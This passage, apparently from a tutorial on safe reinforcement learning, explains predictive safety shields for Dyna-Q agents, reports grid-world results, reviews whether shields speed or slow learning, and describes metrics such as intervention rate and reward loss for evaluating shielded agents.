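Even a shield that enforces only safety can interfere less with the task if it chooses its replacement actions well. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) presents a shield that does this. Dyna-Q is a learning algorithm that keeps a table of the future reward expected from each action in each state. It also builds a model of the environment and trains on simulated steps in that model between real steps.

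The shield checks whether the agent's policy stays safe for the next N steps. If it doesn't, the shield proceeds as follows:

1. It copies the part of the table that covers the states within reach.
2. It simulates many steps in the model, replacing unsafe actions as it would in reality, and updates the copy with the results.
3. It picks the action with the highest value in the updated copy, or occasionally a random one.
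4. It checks that action once more and carries out only a safe one.

The simulation affects only which safe action the agent takes, so errors in it can reduce reward but not safety. Safety depends on a separate model and a fallback controller, which the builder has to supply.

Jin and colleagues tested the shield in two small grids that had changed since training. In the first, new obstacles blocked the learned route. In the second, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third step. The table shows the number of steps the agent took, divided by the fewest possible and averaged over several starting cells.

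| Method | New obstacles | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | Collides | Collides |
| Shield that replaces unsafe actions with "stop" | Never arrives | 1.000 |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | Never arrives | 1.073 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 |
| Agent retrained in the changed grid | 1.000 | 1.354 |

The stopping shield kept the agent safe but left it permanently stuck in front of the new obstacles, just as the clearance rule kept the robot in its room. Under the predictive shield with N = 0, the agent moved in a loop. With one more step of lookahead, it found a way around the obstacles.

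The stopping shield did best at the gate, but only because the gate opened so soon. Jin and colleagues note that if the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, going around would have been quicker, but the stopping shield would still have waited. A builder should therefore test a fallback in several situations, since waiting may happen to be the best plan in one of them.

Looking ahead slows the agent down. Each step in the first grid took 1.15 seconds with N = 1 and 1.76 seconds with N = 2, compared with 0.72 seconds for the retrained agent. The method finds the best safe route only if the model is complete, the horizon is long enough and the obstacles don't move. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps. That is more than half of either grid, so a shield that avoided all of those cells would probably stop the agent from moving.

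### Faster or slower learning

Researchers disagree about whether shields help an agent learn its task. In the experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues, most shielded agents learned faster. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that a shielded agent spends its time in the safe part of the environment, which helps most when rewards are rare. The article also warns that a shield can hinder learning, because exploring unsafe states can help an agent understand its task, and that a strict shield may keep the agent from finding the best policy.

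Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety through Permissibility*, argue that existing shields either cause extreme delays in learning or require a lot of work or computation beforehand. The delays arise mainly when the agent has to learn the shield's model as well as the task. They propose blocking actions that can never be part of an optimal solution along with the unsafe ones, and report faster learning in three standard problems. But the user has to specify these actions. If the user wrongly lists one that the task needs, the agent can't discover the mistake because it never tries the action.

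From these results, a shield seems to speed up learning when accidents would otherwise end most attempts early and a good safe route is easy to find. It seems to slow learning when the only safe route is long or hard to find, as it was for the agent that had to look for a bridge across the lava. Most of the favourable results come from small simulated worlds with accurate models, so they are weak evidence that a shield will save training time on a real machine, and preventing accidents is the better reason to use one.

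### What to measure

The builder should run the agent in simulation with and without the shield, from the same starting states, and count a run as a success only if the agent reaches the goal without breaking the rule. Otherwise, an unshielded robot that scrapes the doorway on its way to the goal would count in favour of removing the shield. The builder should also compare travel times, because a shielded agent may still reach the goal but take three times as long.

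The **intervention rate** is the share of steps in which the shield changes the agent's action. This average can hide a problem, since a robot that runs freely for an hour and then halts for five minutes has a rate of only about 8%. The builder should also record the longest run of consecutive interventions and where it happened. For an agent that picks its actions according to probabilities, Anand and colleagues measure how far the shield shifts those probabilities by adding up the sizes of the changes and halving the total. At the junction, going from 80% and 20% to 40% and 60% is a shift of 40 percentage points, even if the robot takes the turn it would have taken anyway.

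If the model includes the task, the builder can compute the best possible reward with and without the shield and compare both with what the trained agent earns. Suppose the best possible reward is 100 without the shield and 85 with it, and the trained agent earns 60. The rule then accounts for 15 points of the loss, and the other 25 are lost because the agent has not learned the best safe policy. Relaxing the rule would be the wrong response to those 25 points, which more training or a better choice of replacement actions might recover.

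The builder should repeat this for several limits, because task performance can fall gradually or suddenly as the limit tightens. The drone in the wind had to take a detour when the accepted risk was cut from a small amount to none. The robot at the doorway can get through with a required clearance of up to 0.15 m, although steering gets harder as the margin shrinks, and at 0.16 m the task is impossible. A builder who tested only 0.1 m and 0.2 m would see the robot succeed at the first and fail at the second, but wouldn't know how close 0.1 m was to the point where the task becomes impossible.
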